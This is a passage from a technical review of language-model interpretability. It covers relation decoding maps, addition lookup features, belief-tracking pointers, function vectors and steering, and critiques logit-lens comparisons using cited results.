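DLA can also produce a meaningful-looking list of words that has little to do with what a component does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes an MLP whose output reaches the logits through a later head, so that output has to be multiplied by the head's W_OV before the unembedding matrix is applied. Without this step, the words may look plausible but reflect a side effect of the MLP's output. Other components, such as the S-inhibition heads, matter because they change where a later head attends. No single matrix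 would turn the S-inhibition heads' position signal into the right name for every prompt.

Errors of this kind tend to overstate the importance of late layers. In one model, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 most important components from each half had almost the same effect, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

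Tests that intervene on one head at a time can miss heads whose work is duplicated by others. Gema and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on prompts without the relevant passage, then restored individual head outputs from the original prompts to see which helped. The ten heads that helped most included only two of the ten with the highest LOCOS scores in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS ranked several first-layer heads highly, but the intervention did not. Later layers may have overwritten or cancelled what those heads wrote, which would make their high scores an artefact. Alternatively, other heads may do the same work in parallel, so that restoring any one of them makes little difference. The two measurements alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

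## Looking up facts, sums and items in the prompt

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to get "Paris" from its weights, because the word isn't in the prompt to copy. To answer 36 + 59, it has to compute the sum. If a story mentions two drinks, it has to work out which one a question is about. Within each kind of lookup, the operation stays the same from prompt to prompt, but the answer changes.

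Researchers have found something constant in each kind of lookup, but they measured different things. The work on facts mostly compares whole residual-stream vectors, while the work on sums traces individual features. For items in the prompt, the main experiments swap vectors, or parts of vectors, between prompts, and only a weaker check tests attention heads. A constant map between vectors does not by itself show that any single feature has a constant effect.

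### Facts as a map from subject to answer

A relation such as "plays the instrument" links a subject, "Miles Davis", to an object, "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model gets from subject to object in roughly the same way for every subject. They took the residual stream at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, s, and the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, o, which the model turns into its prediction. Their hypothesis was that for each relation

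o ≈ W s + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. Mathematicians call a map of this form affine.

They took W and b from the model's own derivatives instead of training them to fit the answers. Let F be the model's computation from s to o. Its Jacobian J is the matrix that describes how a small change in s changes o. Near an example subject sᵢ,

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)

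Averaging this approximation over eight example subjects gives

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ)

The main tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. The relations included capitals, occupations, past tenses and gender stereotypes. The researchers kept only the facts that GPT-J got right and measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matched GPT-J's.

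W had roughly the right direction but was too small. In four relations the researchers checked, moving from one subject to another changed the output about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, which raised average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59. Almost half of the relations scored above 60%. Country capitals scored 84% to 87%, depending on the prompt's wording, and occupations only 41% to 46%. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies tended to score worst.

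Hernandez and colleagues also tested a simpler hypothesis, that the model applies a relation by adding the same vector to any subject. For these relations, adding a fixed vector was clearly less faithful than using the full map, as was reading s directly with the logit lens.

A map can match the model's answers without describing anything the model uses. To test this, the researchers ran the map backwards. Suppose o is the final vector for "Miles Davis" and o′ is the one for "Cat Stevens", whose instrument is the guitar. The edit

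Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

should make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Using a low-rank approximation of the inverse, edits like this made the new object the model's top prediction 81% of the time, averaged over relations.

The map can also recover an answer from a vector that the logit lens decodes incorrectly. The researchers built 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking the model to complete the same statement. The model almost always repeated the falsehood and ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject and unembedded the result, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

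### The shared part and the part that varies

In the formula W s + b, the vector b is shared by all answers and W s varies with the subject. The split is not quite clean, because subjects of the same kind have a lot in common, and W s includes whatever W makes of those common parts. Regrouping the terms separates the two better:

W s + b = mean of F(sᵢ) + mean of Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)

The first term is the average final vector for the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the anchor, and it resembles the shared push in the apple and car example. The second term depends on how the subject differs from the examples.

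Rohweder and colleagues write that without the scaling factor β, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. The problem seems milder in GPT-J, where average faithfulness was 0.43 with β = 1, compared with 0.17 with β = 0, where the map ignores the subject.

They then tested what each part does by mixing parts from different relations in OLMo-3-7B. For example, for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the anchor for "capital" with the subject term, βWs, for "largest city". They did the same for 24 athletes with the relations for sport and playing position. The table shows how often the result was the right answer for the anchor's relation.

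| Anchor's relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the capital anchor, the map still produced 12 capitals when the subject term came from the wrong relation, but none when there was no subject term. The anchor therefore seems to select the relation, while the subject term supplies information about the particular country or athlete. The samples are small, and even the unmixed map got only 12 of the 22 countries right, while the model got all 22. But the pattern did not depend on one choice of examples, since swapping the subject term changed the count by only one or two on average across 500 other anchors.

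None of this work measured features, but the formula can be applied to them. Suppose a feature with decoder direction d has activation z in the subject's vector. If the map were exactly affine, the feature would add βzWd to the final vector for every subject. Apart from the final normalization, its effect within that relation would be consistent, even if applying the logit lens to d showed nothing meaningful. Finding the tokens it promotes would require multiplying d by W before applying the lens. Real models depart from this because the true slope differs from W and some relations have no good affine map.

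### What the relation maps have in common

Different relations can also share a map. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another. For instance, a map that finds the gender associated with an occupation overlaps with one that finds the gender associated with a university degree. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country of something, instead of one specific relation each. This also explains why the researchers could compress 47 maps with 788 million parameters into a model with fewer than a million that was more faithful than separately estimated maps.

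Some of the overlap is less meaningful. The map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. All of these tests score only the first token of the answer, and different answers can share a first token. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they studied, so a map can score well on this relation by promoting that word, without distinguishing the universities.

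Relations between word forms seem to need less of a constant term. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports 90% faithfulness on these relations using W s alone, close to the result for the full affine map, with similar results across eight languages. This doesn't rule out a shared push, because W s can also contain one.

The method may partly explain why some relations failed in 2023. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more data for each relation and trained a linear map to predict the answer's row of the unembedding matrix from the subject's vector. It found a linear encoding even where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. One of its measures averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so the score is 1 if that answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. In the best layers, the score was 0.69 for facts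 about people and 0.44 for films. This shows that the answer can be read linearly from the vector, but the model might still compute it nonlinearly.

How prominent the answer already is in the subject's vector might predict success better. Rohweder and colleagues estimated a readout from prompts like "France is known for", which name no relation. Across 28 relations, how highly this readout ranked the model's answer correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. They also report that *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that how linear a relation is varies with the model, the layer and the prompt's wording, so a map estimated in one setting is weak evidence about another.

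### Sums as a table of features

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the features that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for lookup. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Each feature can write to several later layers, with a different decoder direction for each layer.

The researchers first traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Some features promoted naming a capital, and others represented Texas. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, it gave other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features produced "Sacramento". As with the anchor and the subject term,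 one part set the kind of answer and another determined which answer of that kind the model gave.

For 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One used approximate sizes to work out that the sum was near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated features for a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers call the feature for adding final digits a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

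There is a mathematical reason for having separate entries. A transcoder feature activates when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If one input stands for the first digit x and another for the second digit y, this sum has the form p(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + c, so

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature that adds separate inputs from the two digits gets the same total input from 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together as from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed its activation threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it too, even though neither makes 5. So no feature can detect a sum directly from separate digit inputs. An intermediate step has to identify particular pairs first.

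The 6-plus-9 feature is also useful outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. It was also active in a column of steadily rising costs and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. In each case there was a reason to predict a number ending in 5, though the texts had little in common.

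Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature on the citation prompt to check that it mattered. This had only a weak direct effect on the output, but a strong indirect effect through later features for sums and answers. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Each entry in the addition table has a consistent effect, but different entries can push the output in different directions. An entry for 6 plus 9 raises numbers ending in 5, such as 15, 25 and 95, while an entry for 9 plus 9 raises numbers ending in 8, such as 18, 28 and 98. If each raised only the ten numbers below 100 with its last digit, the cosine between their effects would be 0. Entries whose sums end in the same digit, such as 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8, could push the output in the same direction. A feature's place in the table therefore predicts its effect on the output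 better than the general label "addition" does.

Even the features for a single sum can support different answers, depending on whether the sum is the final answer or an intermediate step. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model answers 27. Its features for 4 + 5 still push toward "9", but together with features indicating that more steps remain, they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

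These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they omit any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. The intervention on the citation is stronger evidence than the graphs because it changed the output of Claude itself, but it was tested on one prompt.

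### Items in the prompt: pointer, address and payload

To answer a question about what a character in a new story poured into a cup, the model has to use the prompt, because neither a relation map nor an addition table contains the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains.

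The researchers found that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. They call these marks ordering IDs. The model then retrieves information in a pattern they call a lookback:

1. It copies a mark to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information that the model may need, which is the payload.
2. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token.
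3. An attention head matches the pointer, through its query, with the address, through its key.
4. The head brings the payload to the later token.

The model uses this pattern twice to answer the question. First, it uses the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to retrieve the mark for the second drink. It then uses that mark as a pointer to "coffee". "Pointer" here means information used for matching, which is narrower than the pointer-like features described earlier.

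To distinguish a pointer to a word from the word itself, Prakash and colleagues paired each story with a second one that reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks. The answer to the same question then became "tea", the first drink in the second story. They replaced the vector at the last token of the first prompt with the one from the second. The model should answer "tea" if this new vector already contained the retrieved word, but "beer" if it only contained a pointer to the first drink, because the model would follow that pointer in the original story.

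Both happened, at different depths in the 80-layer model. Swapping the vector in any layer from 34 to 52 consistently changed "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. After layer 56, the swap produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56, and from then on the vector holds the answer itself. In the earlier layers it holds a pointer that can lead to "beer" in one story and "tea" in another, so there is no fixed word for the logit lens to find.

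Another experiment tested the match between pointer and address by changing the ordering marks at the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34. When the address and pointer could both update, they still matched and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers froze the vectors at the drinks, which held the addresses, only the pointer changed and the answer switched to the other drink. A related test added sentences about which character could see the other. In several middle layers, changing only one side of the match had no effect, but changing both sides did.

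This is strong evidence about vectors. The researchers also found smaller subspaces (sets of directions within each vector) that carried the pointer or the payload, and swapping only those parts had the same effect. Their evidence about individual heads is indirect, because it comes from comparing the heads' weights with these subspaces. Some late heads' query weights aligned with the pointer and their value weights with the payload. The researchers did not test whether a single SAE feature carries either one.

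Prakash and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the payload after layer 59, similar to the layers in the simpler stories. But the subspaces that held the pointer differed significantly between the two sets, so the model apparently represented the same role in different directions. The researchers treat the BigToM results as preliminary and do not determine why the subspaces differ. The difference does not show that the two pointers affect the output differently, because later heads could respond to both in the same way.

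## Function vectors and the following of a task pattern

Given the text "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually answer "slow". Inferring the task from examples in the prompt and applying it to a new word is called in-context learning. As with copying and lookup, the operation stays the same while the answer changes. But here the model must also get the operation from the prompt, so it needs some internal record of which task it is doing. Researchers have extracted such a record as a single vector, which can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

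### Extracting and adding a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built these vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task t, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head a āₐ(t).
2. Shuffle the example answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
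3. Run the shuffled prompts with one head's output replaced by āₐ(t), and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average this rise over all tasks and keep the heads with the largest values.

The function vector is the sum of these heads' averages:

v(t) = sum over selected heads a of āₐ(t)

In GPT-J, the researchers kept ten heads, which attend mainly to the example answers. Induction heads also attend to these answers, but not all ten heads behaved like induction heads on other repetitive text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scored heads in the same way on 37 tasks and also describes such heads as a different mechanism from induction heads.

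Todd and colleagues added a function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. They tested only words for which the model gave the right answer after ten examples. Across six tasks, adding the vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word x, it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

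*Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models did not improve.

The vector for a task is the same for every word, so its direct effect pushes the logits in the same direction whether the answer is "cold" or "slow". This fixed push can be enough to produce the right answers, so high accuracy doesn't prove that later layers turn it into a different push for each prompt. Suppose that after "France" the model gives "a" a logit of 5, "Paris" 3 and "Rome" 1, and that after "Italy" it gives "a" 5, "Rome" 3 and "Paris" 1. Adding 3 to the logit of every capital city pushes the output in the same direction in both prompts and gives the correct capital the highest logit in each.

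Two of Todd and colleagues' results suggest that function vectors do more than this. First, the vectors' effect drops sharply when they are added in late layers. A large enough direct push toward capitals should still work there, so the vectors seem to depend on later computation. Second, the shuffled prompts already contain answers of the right kind, such as capitals, which should encourage the model to give a capital. Yet GPT-J was right only 39.1% of the time on these prompts, and adding the vector raised this to 90.8%. But Todd and colleagues didn't compare the full logit changes for different words in either case, so we don't know how much of the effect is the same across words.

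Function vectors can also specify what to copy. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector tells GPT-J to copy the first item, another to copy the last item, and a third to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined them:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

This new vector produced the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly for that task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms, with 7% accuracy. Where it works, part of the vector seems to select a position in the list regardless of the word there, much like the position signal in GPT-2 small's name circuit.

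### Rebuilding the vector from its tokens

If a function vector only pushes the output toward certain words, it should be possible to rebuild the vector from a list of those words. Todd and colleagues first applied the logit lens to each vector to find the words it promoted. The top tokens for the country-capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector gave plural nouns. The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the English-French vector gave meaningless fragments.

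They then tried to work backwards from tokens to a vector. Let D(v) be the probabilities that the logit lens gives for a vector v, and let Qₖ be the function vector's own probabilities restricted to its top k tokens. They searched for the vector

v̂ₖ = the v that minimizes the cross-entropy between Qₖ and D(v)

and tested whether v̂ₖ made GPT-J perform the task.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
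|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country-capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English-French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present-past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular-plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens were rarely enough to rebuild a working vector. They worked best for capitals, which fits the idea that the vector works partly by making capital cities in general more likely. Antonyms share no such category, and their rebuilt vector almost never worked. For capitals, 100 tokens did better than all of them, but this probably means little because the result varied by 15 to 18 percentage points between random runs.

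The last column is harder to interpret. All 50,000 or so token probabilities together constrain a vector with a few thousand entries quite tightly, but they don't determine its length, which the final normalization removes. The search also left small mismatches. The rebuilt vectors may therefore have the wrong length, or differ in directions that barely affect the logits but matter in later layers. The test shows that a function vector's top tokens do not describe it adequately, but not that the vector contains something the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

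### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) makes the stronger claim that function vectors can make a model give the right answer through pathways that the logit lens cannot read. The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses and first letters. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". The study uses the base and instruction-tuned versions (Base and Instruct below) of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

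Nadaf's vectors come from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. For each task, template and layer,

v = mean of h with five examples in the prompt − mean of h without examples

where h is the residual stream at the last token. Nadaf added v at many strengths and layers and reported the best accuracy.

A vector from one template can be tested on the seven others, which gives 56 directed pairs per task and 4,032 across the six models. Most vectors transferred well. On Llama Base, average accuracy for antonyms was 0.738 on the same template and 0.744 on the others, although English-Spanish translation fell from 0.833 to 0.656. The cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer. Adding it to a regression that already included the task explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance. Comparing two vectors inside the model may therefore be a poor way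 to judge whether they have the same effect. But transfer accuracy doesn't measure whether two vectors push the output in the same direction either, because they can produce the same answer while changing the other logits differently.

Next, Nadaf applied the logit lens at each layer while the model read prompts without examples or steering. The lens succeeded on a task if the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten more than 10% of the time at the best layer. Steering also had to exceed 10% accuracy. With 12 tasks and six models, there were 72 cases:

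| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected steering to fail in some cases where the lens finds the answer, but found more cases where steering works and the lens does not find it. In one of the most extreme, the capitals task on Llama Base, adding a vector at layer 4 of 32 gave an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens score peaked at 0.056 in the last layer. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions toward answers.

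The vectors' top tokens seem to support this. Depending on the model, an average of 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens matched any correct answer to the task. The past-tense vector steered Llama Base well, but its top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

The first-letter task was a partial exception. On Llama Base, about 82% of its vector's top tokens were single characters, though not specifically the correct letters. The vector is the same for every input word, so it could favour letters in general but not just the correct one for each prompt. Most of Nadaf's other vectors did not favour even the general type of token their task required, whereas Todd and colleagues' vectors for capitals and plurals did. The two studies used different models and extraction methods, either of which might explain the difference.

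### What the lens readings can show

The central comparison has a problem because the steering scores come from steered runs and the lens scores come from unsteered ones. Without steering or examples, Llama Base named the right capital only 8% of the time, so it is not surprising that the answer rarely appeared in the lens output. The lens score of 0.056 was measured without the vector, so it doesn't show how the vector worked.

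The scoring rules also differ. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. If the steered model wrote a quotation mark and then "Paris", steering would succeed and the lens could fail. The problem may be worse for the first-letter task, where the model could write up to three tokens. Nadaf mentions case-sensitive matching only for capitalization. If the other tasks ignored case, repeating the word "apple" would count as giving its first letter. Such false matches are a concern because Gemma Instruct's average steered accuracy on this task was 0.748, but its accuracy with five examples in the prompt was only 0.15.

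Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. For capitals on Llama Base, the highest score at any later layer, with any template, was only 0.078, which is difficult to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.880. At the last layer, the lens applies the same normalization and unembedding matrix as the model, so it gives the model's next-token logits. If the capital were the next token 88% of the time, the lens would have to show it at least that often.

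The discrepancy may arise because the steered model writes something else before the capital. The lens test may also have used the wrong version of the token, since "Paris" with a space before it is a different token from "Paris" without one. Or the two scores may come from different steering settings. Nadaf doesn't resolve the discrepancy, but none of these explanations requires a hidden pathway. Earlier layers can hold an answer in a form that the lens cannot read, but by the last layer the next token has to be readable.

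A fairer test would score the same token in the same steered run. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, a study of word translation, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) feed the correct word to the model one token at a time and average the log-probabilities that the lens gives those tokens. This handles words that span several tokens, but not extra text before the answer.

The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Nadaf reports 10 cases where steering succeeds and the lens fails, but a later table has 14. The difference appears to come from one task, rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. In the first count, the lens succeeded if it showed whether the answer should be positive or negative. In the second, it seems to succeed only if it shows the answer's first token, which would add four cases, one each on Llama Base, Gemma Base, Gemma Instruct and Mistral Instruct.

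A second, more important inconsistency is that Nadaf defines steering success by average accuracy over the eight templates, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best template. The last row below shows the result of applying the stated rule to Nadaf's averages.

| How steering and sentiment are scored | Both succeed | Lens only | Steering only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best template, sentiment as positive or negative | 58 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
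| Best template, sentiment by first token | 54 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Average template, sentiment as positive or negative | 53 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

With the stated rule, the lens succeeds alone almost as often as steering does, so the asymmetry nearly disappears. Even with the best template, the full results contain 12 exceptions to Nadaf's claim that steering accuracy matched or exceeded the lens score in every case. Six are on the sentiment task, and the other six are on Mistral models.

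### The tuned lens and a trained probe

Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens, which applies a learned matrix and offset to each layer's vector before unembedding it. Nadaf restricted the matrix to be diagonal, so it could rescale the vector's entries but not mix them. Training made the transformed vector as close as possible to the residual stream in the last layer. The tuned lens still failed in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was first letters on Llama Instruct, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128, just over the threshold.

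The restriction to a diagonal matrix makes these failures weaker evidence that the answer is missing, because a full matrix might find an answer that a diagonal one cannot. Nadaf argues the reverse. The training objective may also be a poor fit because, as Nadaf notes, most of the variation in the final residual stream has little to do with the answer. A translation can therefore reproduce the stream better without making the answer any clearer. The correction made the average lens score slightly worse on both Llama models and both Mistral models.

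Nadaf then trained a more flexible decoder, a two-layer network called an MLP probe, to predict the answer from the residual stream, and tested it on input words that were not in its training data. Nadaf also trained a control probe on the same activations with the answers shuffled among the inputs, which shows how well a probe can do without using the relation between input and answer. The real probe counted as successful if it put the answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points.

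The probe succeeded in 5 of the 10 original cases. Its best result was for first letters on Gemma Instruct, where it scored 0.912, compared with 0.346 for the control and 0.081 for the logit lens. In that case, the unsteered model held information about the answer that the logit lens did not detect.

The five remaining cases, which Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder tried, are weaker evidence than that description suggests. Three of them involve the colours of objects, a task with only about eight possible answers, so a probe can list them all in its top ten without using the input. The control scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on the six models, which left the real probe almost no room to do better, so the test can't show whether the model represents an object's colour.

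The probe also missed answers that the ordinary logit lens found. On Gemma Base, the lens found the capital 93% of the time and the past tense 67%, but the probe scored zero on both. One likely reason is that each country has its own capital, so for a new country the probe usually had to predict a token that had never been a correct answer during training. A failure by this probe is therefore weak evidence about what the model contains.

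### Mistral compared with Llama and Gemma

The lens readings from steered runs differed between model families. On Mistral Instruct, adding the colour vector raised the lens score from 0.012 to 0.918, and for antonyms the largest rise was from 0 to 1. On Llama and Gemma, the scores hardly changed in the cases where steering had succeeded and the lens had failed. Nadaf proposes that in Mistral the vectors add information about the answer in a form the unembedding matrix can decode, while in Llama and Gemma they change which positions attention heads attend to or which MLP neurons are active.

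Nadaf did not test a simpler explanation. Steered Mistral models might begin with the answer, while Llama and Gemma write something else first in these cases. The lens would then find the answer only in Mistral, even if the vectors worked the same way.

The contrast isn't consistent within model families either. On Mistral Instruct, the capitals vector raised the lens score by at most 0.078, although steering accuracy with the best template reached 0.54. On Llama Base, tasks with higher steering accuracy also tended to show larger rises in the lens score (correlation 0.84), so successful steering usually makes the answer more readable in Llama.

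Nadaf's other evidence does not clearly separate Mistral from the other models. In one experiment, Nadaf steered the model with a vector from the wrong template, then replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from a run that used the right one. Average accuracy was then 0.275 and 0.295 on the two Llama models, 0.220 and 0.177 on Mistral, and 0.207 and 0.101 on Gemma, which puts Mistral between the other two families. Longer vectors transferred slightly better on Mistral Instruct, with a correlation of 0.13, but not on Mistral Base.

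### Features that detect and execute a task

A function vector may combine many features with different roles. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used SAEs to separate these features, mainly in Gemma 1 2B. They started from a task vector, which is closely related to a function vector. They computed it by averaging the residual stream at the arrows in prompts like "hot → cold". Passing this vector directly through an SAE gave many irrelevant features, partly because an average over prompts is unlike the individual activations the SAE was trained on.

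The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights θ directly to minimize

loss on the correct answers + λ (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …)

The method measures the loss while steering the model with the vector rebuilt from those weights, and λ controls how strongly the method favours few features. Across several models, the method removed 50% to 80% of the active features while preserving the task vector's effect. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, an earlier account of the work, reports reducing the number of features from about 100 to about 10.

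Some of the remaining features are task-execution features, which activate just before the model has to complete the task. In the example prompts, about 90% of their total activation was on the arrows. They also activate in ordinary text. For instance, the antonym feature activates on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the antonym appears. Adding one execution feature to a prompt without examples usually improved predictions on one task or a group of related tasks. Several translation tasks shared a general translation feature, and separate features seemed to specify the language.

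Task-detection features activate when an example completes the task. About 97% of their activation was on the example answers, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". Ablating detection features made the matching execution features much less active on most tasks. The test held attention patterns fixed, so the effect came from the information that attention heads carried forward, not from changes in those patterns. The effect was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

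Detection and execution features affect the answer by different routes. A detection feature writes at the position of an earlier example, so it can affect the logits at the final arrow only through attention. Applying the logit lens to it would show which tokens it promotes immediately after the example's answer, where the next token is normally a line break. An execution feature is active at the final arrow, so it can affect the answer both directly and through later layers.

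Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how much each feature reduced the loss on correct answers, not which other words it promoted. Both kinds of feature made correct answers more likely, but this doesn't show whether their output directions changed from prompt to prompt. Suppose the right capital has a probability of 0.1% and all capitals together have 5%. A feature that raises every capital's logit by 3 increases the right one's probability to about 1%, and the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6 nats. The feature would appear to help with every country even though it promoted the same words each time.

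Some execution features may well work like this. A feature for "-ing" forms could promote words ending in "-ing". This is less plausible for antonyms, because the answer in one prompt can be the input in another. A feature that always promoted both "hot" and "cold" would not help the model produce the right one. The feature might instead promote adjectives in general, with later layers selecting the right one. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing all the logit changes that one feature causes across prompts with different answers.

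## Roles that do have a common output direction

Roles that do not depend on a particular word in the prompt are the most likely to have a common output direction. For example, a feature that puts the next verb into the past tense could promote the same large class of verbs every time, and a component that makes the model less confident need not favour any word. The evidence comes from the unembedding matrix, grammatical features and neurons in the last layer, and only some of it concerns logit changes.

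### Word pairs that differ in one respect

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked whether a contrast such as male and female has its own direction in the unembedding matrix. They used pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", or "April" and its French translation "avril". Let n be the final residual-stream vector after normalization, and let u(t) be the row of U for token t. The model's preference within a pair depends only on the difference between two rows:

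log [P("queen") / P("king")] = n · (u("queen") − u("king"))

Suppose that for every male-female pair this difference points along the same direction c:

u(female word) − u(male word) = α c, with α > 0

The vector c is the same for every pair, though the number α may vary. If a vector has a positive dot product with c, adding it to n raises "queen" relative to "king", "woman" relative to "man" and "actress" relative to "actor". One fixed vector can therefore serve the role whichever of these words the prompt calls for.

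To test this, the researchers needed a measure of alignment, and the ordinary cosine between rows has a problem. If every row of U is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the final vectors by its inverse transpose, the model's probabilities stay the same but the cosines change. Park and colleagues therefore used a different inner product,

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary. They wanted contrasts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, to be perpendicular. They also assumed that learning that a random vocabulary word is French reveals little about its gender. These requirements leave several possible inner products, and the researchers had no principle for picking this one over the rest.

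It does have a useful meaning in terms of logits. The researchers turn a contrast c into a steering vector by computing C⁻¹c. Take two such vectors, add each to n separately, and subtract the average from each resulting logit change. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the dot product of the two changes is

V (C⁻¹c₁)ᵀ C (C⁻¹c₂) = V ⟨c₁, c₂⟩

So two contrasts are aligned under this inner product exactly to the extent that their steering vectors have the same output direction.

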